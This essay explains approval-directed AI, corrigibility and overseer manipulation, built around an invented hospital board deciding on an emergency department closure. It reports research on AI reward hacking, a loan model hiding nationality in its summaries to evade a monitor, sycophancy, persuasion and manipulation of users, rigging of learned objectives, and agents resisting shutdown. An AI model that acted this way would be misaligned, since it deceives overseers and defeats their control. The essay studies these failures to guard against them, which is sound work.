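# Asking a Fallible Human Overseer Safely: Small Approval Questions and the Judgement They Stand For

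## Why a powerful AI would ask a person small questions

An AI system that acts for somebody has to find out what that person wants done, and the obvious way is to ask. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, call that person the overseer. The overseer can also be a group, such as a committee, as long as the AI ought to follow the group's judgement. A query is anything the AI asks the overseer, including the context it supplies, such as the summary at the top, the options it chose to mention, and their order.

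People already oversee AI agents (systems that carry out long chains of actions on their own) partly by approving what they do, but they can't approve every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends having humans decide at selected points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. This recommendation leaves open what the AI should ask at those points.

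Suppose the AI knows more than the overseer and plans further ahead. If it asks whether a whole plan is good, the overseer may be unable to tell and will rely on the AI's own arguments for the plan. If it asks nothing, it acts on a guess. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai (2018) raised the related worry that an AI that learns from a person in large chunks risks corrupting the person, distorting the judgement it was trying to learn, while an AI that learns in small chunks misses some of what the person knows. Dai saw no clearly safe way between the two.

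### A board and a small emergency department

In an invented case, a board of seven runs a large city hospital and a small emergency department in a market town, and must decide whether to close the emergency department. The board is the overseer. An AI with access to the hospital's records advises the board, drafts the plans and would carry out much of the work.

About 30,000 people live closest to the small department, which treats about 40 patients a day. Two of its five senior doctor posts are vacant. If it closed, 27,000 of those people would have to drive 12 minutes longer, and the other 3,000, who live in the hill villages, 35 minutes longer. Closing it would free up $4 million a year, enough to keep a heart team on duty at the city hospital every night. At the city hospital, 94 percent of beds are occupied.

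Research on real closures doesn't settle the matter. *Effects of service changes affecting distance/time to access urgent and emergency care* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual case for closing, which is that severely ill patients do better in a few specialist centres. Across 12 studies, it found no convincing evidence either way on whether such changes affect the risk of death for emergency patients in general. In one American study, however, heart attack patients whose journey grew by more than 30 minutes had a death rate at 90 days 6.58 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 2.49 to 10.68). The effect was weaker for increases of 10 to 30 minutes, and there was none below 10. Only 0.2 percent of patients in an earlier study were in the worst group, so a regional average can hide poor results in the hill villages.

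Ridha, Steiner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergency Department Closures and Patient Outcomes* that closures raised one-year mortality by 2.39 percent at nearby hospitals that were already crowded, but made no significant difference at those with spare capacity. After one closure, neighbouring departments saw 15.46 percent more homeless patients but only 2.69 percent more housed ones. But 60-day mortality fell after England created a high-volume specialist department, and several studies found that the strain on neighbouring hospitals faded within one to four years. Nearly all of this evidence is observational, and only two of the 12 studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed compared closures with independent sites where nothing had changed.

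The board doesn't know whether the town's nurses would move to the city, whether the ambulance service would station a vehicle in the hills, or how soon the crowding would ease. It also hasn't worked out how much added risk to 3,000 people it would accept in return for better care for everyone else, and hospital records can't settle that because it isn't a question of fact.

Suppose the AI asks, "Is this plan to close the department good?" If it adds that there is no convincing evidence of more deaths among emergency patients in general, the board may well say yes. The same board may say no if the AI instead mentions that heart attack patients with the longest extra journeys died more often. Both statements are true, so if the AI can predict the board's response to each, the answer mostly reflects which one the AI chose to include, not the board's judgement.

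Not asking is also risky, because the AI would have to guess what the board wants. This board has never closed a department before, so the minutes of its meetings contain no close precedent. The AI has read them all and might still guess well, but a wrong guess would be hard to reverse once the department's staff have left.

### Acting on the rating a person would give

Paul Christiano (2014), in *Approval directed agents*, described an AI that is guided by its overseer's judgement but usually predicts that judgement instead of asking for it. The AI estimates how the overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

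An approval-directed agent picks the action a with the highest expected R(a), the rating the overseer would give it. A goal-directed agent instead picks the action whose consequences have the highest expected U, where U is some measure of how good an outcome is. A goal-directed adviser whose U is higher when fewer people in the region die would close the department or keep it open according to its forecasts, and would treat any disagreement from the board as an obstacle to plan around. An approval-directed adviser would have to consider how the board would rate leaving the villagers' objections out of the briefing, and the board would rate that badly.

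It matters a good deal whether R measures approval or endorsement. Approval is the rating the overseer gives, or would give, to a proposed action, and it can be hasty or misinformed. Endorsement is the judgement the overseer would stand by after adequate time, information and undistorted thought. A short forum post, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, makes a helpful comparison with AlphaZero, the chess program. AlphaZero's network proposes a move immediately, but the program may choose a different one after a long search through the possible continuations. Approval can be like the initial proposal, while endorsement is like the choice made after the search.

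Christiano's phrase "at length" makes approval closer to endorsement. In *Abstract approval-direction* he scores an action by how good the operator would consider it "upon reflection", and notes that a formal version would need to define both the operator and the reflection. But he worried that a person who thought for a very long time might end up with different priorities or believe they were living in a simulation, so he leaned towards something like a few hours at a desk under normal conditions.

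The design has an obvious drawback, which Christiano acknowledges. The agent acts only when the action looks good to the agent and would look good to the overseer, so the decision is limited by whichever of them has the weaker judgement. For example, an approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, even though they may lose the game.

He accepted this for three reasons. The overseer in the formula is hypothetical, so he can think for longer than any real person could, with the help of assistants, powerful computers and even hindsight. The overseer can also judge very small steps. He might rate a chess program's choices about which lines to explore, rather than its final move, and a system built out of billions of such choices could end up much smarter than he is. The overseer can also become more capable over time, because each AI can advise on, or help with,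 the oversight of its successor.

The rest of the case concerns mistakes by the designers. An AI with a slightly mistaken goal works against its users and has a motive to hide the mistake. Christiano thought approval-direction would "fail gracefully". If an apathetic overseer rated actions superficially, the result would be a half-hearted agent, and somebody would soon notice. He seems right about the agent's motives, but he seems to underestimate the damage. A board that skims the plan and approves it ends up with a closed department even if nobody was malicious.

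Little is locked in, either. A goal-directed AI with the wrong goal, or with bad starting assumptions about the world, may never correct them by itself. An approval-directed AI that meets an unforeseen situation does what the overseer would approve of in that situation, so nobody has to settle the matter beforehand. With approval it can even revise its own reasoning or change its overseer. (That last freedom cuts both ways, since somebody could talk the board into handing its role to a worse judge.)

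This openness to correction is most of what alignment researchers mean by corrigible. A corrigible AI is disposed to keep the overseer informed, accept correction and leave the overseer in control. Christiano (2017) argued in *Corrigibility* that when the overseer presses the off button, such an agent turns off simply because the overseer wants it to. A goal-directed agent has an ongoing reason to resist, because changing its goal would make the original goal harder to achieve. Christiano also thought that, even without a very accurate model of people, an AI could predict that they object to being misled. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long been more pessimistic about the problem, suggested that this only seems easy from a human point of view. Christiano replied that recognising a deception is easier than inventing one. His optimism was limited to situations like those the AI met in training,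 and he set aside whether its predictions would stay reliable elsewhere.

The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. Christiano imagines an AI deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The AI puts the chance of collapse at 1 percent and believes the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge is sound. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so the AI drives. Christiano suggests giving a low rating to any crossing made without knowing that the bridge is safe, or making the ratings reflect the size of the loss, and preferably both. If a collapse rates 0 and needless caution rates 0.995, waiting has a higher expected rating than driving. A plain yes or no on the closure has the same flaw as the first scale, because it doesn't indicate how much worse a wrong closure would be than a wrong delay.

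### What the approach has going for it in tests

For a decade this was mostly a theoretical argument. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned it into a training method in *MONA* (2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by reward, credits each action with the rewards that follow later. Their method credits an action only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be.

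In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for its code and then wrote the code. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but weak tests, so its measured score was high even though its code was bad. The model trained on approval got a lower measured score but did better on good tests that the researchers had held back. In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its own summary, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, but the approval-trained model didn't. When the researchers derived the approval from simulated outcomes instead of a judgement of the step itself, the model again conveyed nationality through the summary.

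These were toy tasks. The two that used language models ran for two steps each, on a model that was already modest in 2025, and automated graders replaced human overseers. So the results support the claim that approval removes the incentive for multi-step schemes, but they don't show that people rate well. Farquhar and colleagues also think their method would make it difficult or impossible to find superb moves that look like blunders to top players. The Go program AlphaGo played one against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

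They also prove that the trained agent has no incentive to control later rewards but still has one to influence the approval of its current step, for instance by making a human rater think the action will turn out well. Letting the agent argue for its action before the rating can make this more likely, so the explanation that helps the hospital board understand a plan also gives the AI its best chance to mislead the board. This complicates Christiano's proposal in *Concrete approval-directed agents* to raise the overseer's ability through such explanations, which other AI systems would help the overseer check.

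Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, follows the researcher Abram Demski in separating two easily confused designs. An agent that tries to get a high score from a human evaluator will do well by brainwashing her, whereas an agent that weighs its plans by her present judgement will drop the brainwashing plan because she would hate it. But no person can look at every plan, since, as Byrnes points out, even someone going about an ordinary day considers several a second. A learned imitation of the overseer therefore has to do nearly all the judging, and something may go wrong wherever its judgements differ from hers. The imitation also can't rate a plan that the real overseer wouldn't understand. Byrnes rejects Christiano's methods for solving these problems but still thinks the underlying idea is worth rescuing.

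### Four questions in place of one

If the lesser ability sets the limit, one way to raise the limit is to ask the overseer only things the overseer is able to judge. The AI could drop "Is this plan good?" and ask the board:

1. Should a death in the hill villages count the same as a death in the city?
2. If more than nine in ten of the city hospital's beds are full on the closing date, should the closure wait?
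3. May the plan rely on an extra ambulance that the ambulance service has promised but not yet paid for?
4. Would you delay the vote by three months so that the villagers can speak first?

A board member can answer any of these in a minute or two, without reading sixty pages of argument, and can't tell from them whether the AI favours closing. Answering the third carelessly makes one assumption in the plan unreliable, whereas a careless answer to the large question could close the town's emergency department.

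The four questions can still mislead the board. The beds are 94 percent full today, so answering yes to the second question stops the closure for now, and a member who doesn't know that figure won't realise she has just voted on the closure. None of the questions covers homeless patients. Even after answering all four, the board might be appalled by the plan the AI built from the answers.

So the AI needs skill as well as good intentions. It has to split the decision into pieces that the board can judge and whose answers together amount to an answer about the closure. It also has to ask about those pieces without influencing the answers. For example, "nine in ten" sounds like an official safety limit, and a member with no view about bed numbers may adopt it because the AI mentioned it.

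The board has perhaps an hour, and there are hundreds of things the AI might ask. The AI should use the hour for questions whose answers could change the plan. That probably rules out the colour of the signs, and may well rule out the first question if every member would obviously give the same answer. The AI must predict the board's answers to everything else, such as whether it would accept a minor injuries clinic in the old building. Christiano suggested that when the stakes are high, the overseer should sometimes make the AI consult the real person even though it already predicts the answer correctly. An AI with that habit will also ask when it is confident but wrong.

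Some of the answers the AI gets will be mistakes. A tired board member might misread the third question, or say that all deaths count the same and an hour later reason as if they didn't. The AI has to treat each answer as evidence of what the board would endorse, and allow for error. But an AI that sets aside the board's answers whenever it thinks the board is mistaken is no longer corrigible, even if it is usually right about the mistakes.

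## How being asked can corrupt the answer

An adviser's questions should sometimes change minds. If a board member stops supporting a closure this summer because the AI tells her that 94 percent of the city hospital's beds are full, her judgement has probably improved. If she stops supporting it because the AI's question used the word "abandon", the wording has probably distorted her judgement.

Being asked corrupts an overseer's judgement when it changes that judgement in a way the overseer would not endorse. If a board member turns against a plan because she slept badly, she has made a mistake, but it isn't corruption because the question didn't cause it.

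Informing, persuading and manipulating are things a speaker does, while corruption happens to the listener. Informing gives the listener a truth she lacked, persuading aims at a particular conclusion, and manipulating tries to bring her to one by means she would object to if she noticed them. An honest AI with no view about the closure can therefore corrupt the board by accident, and a manipulative AI can try to and fail. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India, which measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change.

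The endorsement also has to come from an overseer whom the suspect question hasn't already changed. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, points out that a brainwashed person is by definition happy to have been brainwashed.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the board votes to close after a truthful briefing that leaves out the heart attack finding. If that finding would have reversed the vote, the briefing corrupted it. If the board would have voted the same way, the vote is unaffected, but the members are now more confident in it than they would be with all the evidence. That extra confidence could matter a week later, when they decide how much to spend on an ambulance for the hills. No briefing can include everything, so the AI has to predict which omissions would change an answer.

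A sound argument can change what somebody values. A member who grew up in the hill villages might give deaths there extra weight. The AI asks whether she would accept a member born in the city favouring the city in the same way, and she gives up her own favouritism. If she would still agree with that change after a week's thought and after hearing the best replies to the argument, the definition doesn't count it as corruption.

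Max Harms, an alignment researcher whose proposal Byrnes discusses, suggests a stricter rule that compares a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalises the AI for the difference. Under this rule the AI may tell you that a shop is closed, which only changes your plans, but it shouldn't tell you harrowing stories about pigs that change how much you care about pigs. Harms offers the rule as a stopgap and regrets that it would discourage even a chat about the history of philosophy. It seems a reasonable place to start for an adviser that nobody has reason to trust yet, since the board can learn about moral philosophy from other sources.

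The definition does worse when the order of the arguments matters. Suppose there are two good arguments about the villages, and the member is permanently persuaded by whichever she hears first. She would endorse either result, so the definition permits both and the AI can choose between them. A commenter on Byrnes's essay describes an idea from the Alignment Research Center that reduces the AI's freedom to choose. The AI acts only if the person's possible future selves would approve as a group, including the selves who would exist if it had acted differently. An advertisement that makes its viewers want a world full of paperclips fails the test, because most of the selves who never saw it would be horrified. The commenter concedes that the result depends on how much weight each self gets, and expects the scheme to fail for extremely intelligent AIs if it relied only on future humans.

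A member asked about waiting if "more than nine in ten" beds are full may have had no earlier view about the number for the question to change. If she adopts the figure, she might still reject it on learning that the AI picked it for being round. But perhaps she would have accepted 85 or 95 percent if the question had used that figure instead, and would defend either after long reflection. If so, there is no uncorrupted answer to find, and the AI should report that the board has no view about the number. It should then ask about something the board does have a view on, such as how long a patient may wait on a trolley.

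### Whether there is a line to draw

Some contributors to alignment forums have long argued that nothing fundamental separates an acceptable query from an unacceptable one, and that every attempt to draw a practical boundary has failed in much the same way. Good interviewers draw this boundary every day, and a machine that understands people as well as they do could presumably draw it too, but the objectors doubt its motives. An AI might recognise a leading question and ask it anyway because the answer suits its purposes.

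Byrnes goes further and doubts that the concept of manipulation is sound. When Bob lies to somebody about what a button does and she presses it, people attribute the press to Bob's will, not hers. According to Byrnes, this relies on an intuitive picture in which a person's will causes actions but has no causes itself. Real decisions have causes, including hunger, upbringing and the last thing the person heard. The better an AI can predict the board, the harder the picture is to apply, because the AI can foresee the effect of every briefing it could give, and of saying nothing. The words also express approval or disapproval, since people tend to call a conversation "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

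He then looks for a replacement and finds none that would serve:

- Measuring an AI's influence by the size of its effects doesn't work, since plain facts can have enormous effects.
- Abram Demski has suggested identifying an agent as something whose ends are easier to predict than its means. However, a person whom an AI has brainwashed into wanting paperclips, and who pursues them cleverly, still passes.
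- Comparing a person's conclusions with what she would conclude after unlimited reflection, which is close to the idea of endorsement, seems to Byrnes worth considering. He isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result, and he doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it.
- The AI could have no aim at all regarding what people end up wanting. Byrnes likes this best but thinks it makes for a useless adviser, because explaining something difficult requires caring whether the listener understands.

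He fears that an AI with a goal of its own and a rule against manipulation might shift a society's norms a little at a time and classify each shift as helpful advice.

Several people replied that Byrnes gives up too much. One commenter described deception without mentioning free will: A says something false or partial, B forms a wrong belief and acts on it, and the action serves A's preferences. Byrnes agrees that particular examples needn't involve free will. Demski suggests asking whether a change of opinion is legitimate, which roughly means that the person would defer to it in advance. Most people would defer to what they will think after reading the file, but not to what they will think when drunk. Many refuse heroin even though they know that taking it would make them want more. Demski admits that what makes a change legitimate is probably as complicated as human values, so his proposal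 doesn't specify exactly which changes qualify.

Two other suggestions are more practical for an AI that asks questions. The first is that the AI should aim for the board to understand the evidence fully, but not for any particular vote. This at least partly answers Byrnes's complaint about useless advisers. The second is to check whether the outcome depends on the listener. An AI that aims for the closure will find a way to persuade every board, whereas boards with different priorities will still vote differently if the AI is only advising them. Developers could test this by having the AI brief many simulated boards. The test would wrongly flag some facts that should convince everyone, such as a report that the department's roof is about to collapse.

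Requiring the AI to disclose anything the person might consider manipulative would not ensure that she decides for herself. An AI still aiming for a particular outcome would work around her too. It could steer her away from asking, or arrange for someone more easily satisfied to ask instead.

Byrnes seems right that no definition would hold up against an AI searching for gaps in it. But most people can tell the bed figures from the word "abandon", so a blurred line can still be useful as long as the AI has no reason to stay as close to it as possible. The AI's incentives therefore matter more than the wording of the definition, though good incentives aren't enough either.

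### Harm without intent

Wei Dai worries that an AI could damage people's values while sincerely trying to serve them. Machine-learning systems fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a normally accurate system badly wrong, and they often fail in situations unlike their training. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be immune to such failures. An AI trying to learn what people like most will in effect search for adversarial examples without meaning to, because it will look for the options and descriptions that get the strongest response, and some of those responses will be malfunctions.

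The hospital's AI might draft 500 versions of the closure plan and present the one the members are likely to enjoy most. If that version names the new heart unit after the town's much-loved late doctor, it may win for a reason unrelated to anyone's health. In Dai's larger examples, an AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, or invent something far more addictive than today's video games. It could also produce wrong but extremely persuasive philosophical arguments, perhaps because somebody asked it for help with philosophy.

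Rohin Shah, who later helped to develop the training method MONA, thought the analogy was weaker than it seems. He expected people's quick judgements of value to be "horribly wrong" in unfamiliar conditions, but noted that people can also reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. This ability has kept working in conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they learned from. Dai replied that people often use slow reasoning to justify the quick judgements it is supposed to check, and that cults and conspiracy theories show how successful even human persuaders can be. Shah agreed, on balance, that persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist.

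He also mentioned that combining several machine-learning models mostly doesn't protect against adversarial examples, because an example that fools one model tends to fool models of other designs. Likewise, seven board members with similar careers may not be much safer than one.

Experiments with people support some of Dai's case. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known one in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They told 152 students that a disease would probably kill 600 people and asked them to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 percent chose the first. Another 155 students chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. The second had a one-third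 chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first.

So a change of wording moved 50 percent of the answers, though nothing in the question was false and the person asking had nothing to gain. The students were answering an imaginary question, and a board with a real hospital to run may take more care. But subtracting 400 from 600 is easy, and explicit reasoning of the kind Shah had in mind would have shown that the two versions were equivalent. Presumably most of the students had no reason to do the subtraction, because each saw only one version. An AI that showed the board both versions would give it a reason to check.

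People can also fail to notice when someone changes their answer. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues had 120 people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches, and often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) repeats this with people comparing pieces of AI-written text, the kind of work that produces training data for chatbots. Fifty people took part online, and the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected texts in 200 trials. Some participants who missed the swap gave reasons that fitted the text they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, as if they partly remembered it, or gave vague reasons. Some may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, but the recorded answer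 is wrong either way. The judgements weren't very stable to begin with, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance.

Board members presumably hold firmer views about their own hospital than these people held about unfamiliar text. But suppose the AI mishears the board and reads back that the closure may rely on the promised ambulance, when the board had decided that it may not. A tired member might accept this and supply a reason, and the AI would then have what looks like good evidence that its mistaken version is correct.

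### When the answer is part of the score

An AI can also benefit from getting a particular answer. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that if pursuing an AI's goal involves its users, the AI has by default an incentive to "optimize" them too. This applies even to an AI whose only goal is to follow instructions. Such an AI might choose the policy that makes it most likely to carry out the user's instructions. If its objective treats those instructions as a variable that its own behaviour can affect, it can raise its score by getting the user to give easier ones. This problem doesn't arise if the objective treats the instructions as fixed.

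Closing this department is fairly easy, but keeping it open means finding two senior doctors who want to live in a market town. An adviser scored on fulfilling the board's wishes would therefore score higher if the board wished for closure, although the adviser has no bias against the town.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when an AI that learns its objective from people has this incentive. They call the learning uninfluenceable if the AI's actions can reveal the right objective but can't alter it. In symbols, R is a possible objective, μ is a possible state of the world (including what the people in it want), and h is everything the AI has done and seen. Learning is uninfluenceable if

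P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum is over all μ. What the AI does and sees affects its view of R only by showing which world it is in.

The original example is a child who asks either its mother or its father whether to become a banker or a doctor. The same setup applies to an AI that asks a hospital board whether to close a department. The AI can ask question A, which mentions the finding about emergency patients in general, or question B, which mentions the heart attack patients. It then treats the board's answer as final. It gets 10 points for closing the department if the board wants it closed, and 1 point for keeping it open if the board wants it open.

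If the board has a settled view, it gives the same answer to both questions. The AI doesn't know the answer beforehand, and asking either question reveals it, so the learning is uninfluenceable.

Now suppose the AI knows the board will answer "close" to A and "keep it open" to B. A is worth 10 points and B is worth 1, so it asks A. It learns nothing, since it could have predicted both answers. Suppose asking A also loses the AI a point whatever the board wants. A is still worth 9 points and B is worth 1, so the AI accepts a penalty that leaves it worse off by either objective, just to end up with the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning riggable.

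A process can be unriggable without being uninfluenceable. Suppose the AI thinks the board's answers to A and to B are each equally likely to be yes or no, independently of each other. Then neither question favours closure on average, so the process is unriggable. But some boards would answer the two questions differently, and for those boards the AI's choice of question would determine the answer. An unriggable process can even reverse the objective. The paper gives the example of a chess program that learns from a coin toss which side should win, and that can secretly swap the two results beforehand. The odds stay at 50:50, but the program now always has to lose, which is much easier.

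Armstrong and colleagues simulated the family example on a small grid, where the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, and took the mother's answer as the correct one. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked over to ask the mother, although it already knew her answer, and scored 9.5. An agent with uninfluenceable learning went straight to the money and scored 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the first agent avoided them, because until it asked, it could treat banking as half right. It scored 4.9 by its own reckoning but −0.1 by the correct objective. An AI that expects a disappointing answer from the board has the same motive to leave the question off the agenda.

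The paper's remedy is for the AI to learn from an answer it can't influence. An AI told to maximise whatever objective somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't affect that objective, but if somebody will write it in an hour's time, the AI can write its own. If the AI is told to maximise what somebody would have written had they never switched it on, it can still tamper with the envelope but gains nothing by doing so. The hospital's AI could likewise try to follow the answers the board would have given on a question sheet written by the board's clerk.

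This removes the incentive but doesn't guarantee a good answer. The clerk may have written a leading question. In the simulation, "what the mother says" was the correct objective only because the researchers chose it as the default. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is a real drawback, because much of corrigibility is being able to correct an AI while it runs.

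### Credit for one question at a time

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, addresses the incentive differently. It trains the agent to maximise only each action's own score, rᴵ + rᴬ, which is the action's immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of its later usefulness.

Suppose the AI asks the board forty questions over six weeks and gets a reward if the board approves a plan at the end. Ordinary training can reward a first-week question for making members nervous about the vacant posts, if nervous members are more likely to approve the plan in the sixth week. With MONA, somebody rates that question without seeing how the board later votes, so training doesn't reward the AI for using the question to influence that vote.

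Farquhar and colleagues ran two-step experiments with language models, and also studied longer sequences with a simpler agent that pushes boxes around a grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera would see the box and end the episode. It could earn more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera, whereas the fully myopic agent pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, the agent had to look further ahead to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

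MONA has an important gap, because an AI can also cheat in a single action. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't solve sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. A leading question is a similar problem. MONA should discourage a six-week campaign to sway the board, but it does nothing about the word "abandon" in question seven unless whoever rates that question notices it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

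Where the approval comes from also matters. An overseer might hand the rating to better forecasters, for example by letting traders bet on how well each action will turn out. In the loan experiment, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. Traders might spot the nationality hidden in the summary and correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the cheat. A hospital could make the same mistake if it approved questions according to whether they were likely to "produce a clear decision".

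MONA misses some good strategies, and in January 2025 its developers thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. They recommended closer monitoring instead, but warned that training an AI against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor, as the loan model did.

### What AI systems do to people's answers

These arguments matter more because AI systems can be good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, whom the researchers paid to prepare and who could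 win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The second experiment is the most useful for designing questions. The AI systems had been writing 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. The researchers then held the AI to about 50 words at human typing speed, by which time the debaters had practised against it for eight hours. Its lead over them fell from 4.1 points to zero. This suggests much of the danger comes from the volume of material, and that a board would be safer with short questions than with a long conversation. Short messages can still be harmful, though, since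 the coached debaters were still moving people by 9.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far AI systems shifted people's views, but a shift isn't necessarily corruption, because some people might have endorsed it after checking the facts. The researchers had also told the systems to persuade, so the results show what the systems can do, not what they would do when only asking for a decision.

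Somebody else's AI might well have such instructions, and this is the second of two problems that Dai thinks researchers neglect. A firm that runs private ambulances could use its own AI to influence the board's vote. The attacker can easily measure success by whether the board votes as the firm wants. A defending AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a good measure of that. The board could refuse to talk to outsiders, but then it would never hear from the villagers. Dai adds that people who are unsure of their values are at a disadvantage against people with simple aims. Knowledge seems to offer only a little protection. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

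An AI can also learn from training to manipulate or mislead people without anybody asking it to persuade. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to manipulate susceptible users while behaving well with the rest. The same year, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings made a model's answers more convincing to people with limited time, but no more correct.

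More recent work explains when this is likely. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, training harder on feedback scores makes a model more sycophantic if flattering answers are more common among its highest-scoring answers than among its answers generally. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that automated graders can have the same effect if their instructions describe supportiveness or courtesy as agreeing with the user and avoiding correction. That claim doesn't extend to other ways of making a model kind.

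*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chatbots in public use whose developers built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or click a thumbs-up. The predictions agreed well with the developers' other measures of quality, but the developers concluded that they couldn't safely train on them directly. Users tend to click thumbs-up when exchanging thanks at the end of a conversation, so training on those clicks would reward flattery. The developers now use the predictions only to help rank candidate replies.

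Their other finding is more relevant to an AI that is supposed to ask before it acts. Users often gave their thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to an early clarifying question. The predictor therefore favoured long answers over questions, and a chatbot trained on it would learn to stop asking.

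## Splitting a decision into questions too simple to mislead

In the persuasion experiments, the AI systems lost their lead over the coached debaters when limited to about 50 words at a time. Years earlier, Paul Christiano had proposed a much stricter limit, under which the overseer would see only questions so short and ordinary that researchers could find out beforehand whether any of them does harm.

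A board member with a day to study a briefing can read any part of it, including a passage written to mislead her. A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at inputs from a fixed, finite list. One commentator calculated that a list of 100 million inputs could cover any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, about ten words of typical English, or six pixels of a greyscale image. That is enough for the question "Is this plan good?" but not for a sixty-page plan, so the overseer has to judge the plan without anybody reading it.

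### Answering a question nobody has read

Christiano's method for splitting a decision this way, which he calls meta-execution, uses many copies of the overseer. Nobody can copy a board member, so in practice each copy would be an AI that has learned to answer small questions as she would.

The copies exchange messages made up of text and pointers, which are labels that stand for other messages or other copies. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, gives multiplication as an example. A copy that has to multiply 300 by 5,019 can replace both numbers with pointers, so that the next copy sees only "What is #1 * #2?" That copy can ask another whether #1 equals 1 without seeing either number, or it can open a pointer to see the number it stands for.

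When a copy receives a message, it can open a pointer, create a new copy, send a message to another copy and see the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked. No copy can change an existing message. This keeps the work simple, because a copy can give a good reply to the message it received without knowing who else is using it.

The first message is, in effect, the question of what an AI with this memory should do after receiving this input, where both the memory and the input are pointers. The reply is also a message, so further copies have to turn it into an action. They ask for its first character, then for the rest, and if necessary use yes-or-no questions to identify each character. To make sure the process ends, the first copy gets a budget of perhaps a billion operations. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one operation, and a copy that asks a question must give some of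 its budget to the copy that answers.

Suppose the hospital's AI is checking whether the closure would put any group of residents at greater risk. It starts with the question "Does #1 put any group at greater risk, according to #2?", where #1 is the closure plan and #2 is the file of research.

1. The first copy opens neither pointer. It asks one copy to list the groups whose journey would get longer, and another for the increase in journey time that the research links with more deaths. It gets back two new pointers, #3 and #4.
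2. It asks another copy whether any group in #3 has an increase greater than #4.
3. That copy learns that #3 has two entries and has a separate copy compare each of them with #4.
4. One of these copies opens its pointers, sees 35 and 30, and replies yes. The other sees 12 and 30, and replies no.
5. The first copy learns that the plan puts one group at greater risk, and asks how many people are in it.

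The copy that compared 35 with 30 isn't told that the numbers are minutes or that a hospital is involved. If a letter in the file describes the closure as "abandonment", one copy may see that word, but its whole task might be to list what the word can mean, and it doesn't vote on the closure. A villager's moving and entirely fair account of her husband's heart attack is handled the same way.

### How weak overseers add up to a strong one

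Splitting lets a group take account of far more than any member could read. If every copy may ask 16 questions and the splitting goes five levels deep, the bottom level alone has more than a million copies. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes how such help could make the overseer stronger over time. The overseer is Hugh and the approval-directed AI is Arthur. While Hugh decides how to rate an action, he can consult a second Arthur. Hugh also oversees this second Arthur, again with Arthur's help, and so on without end.

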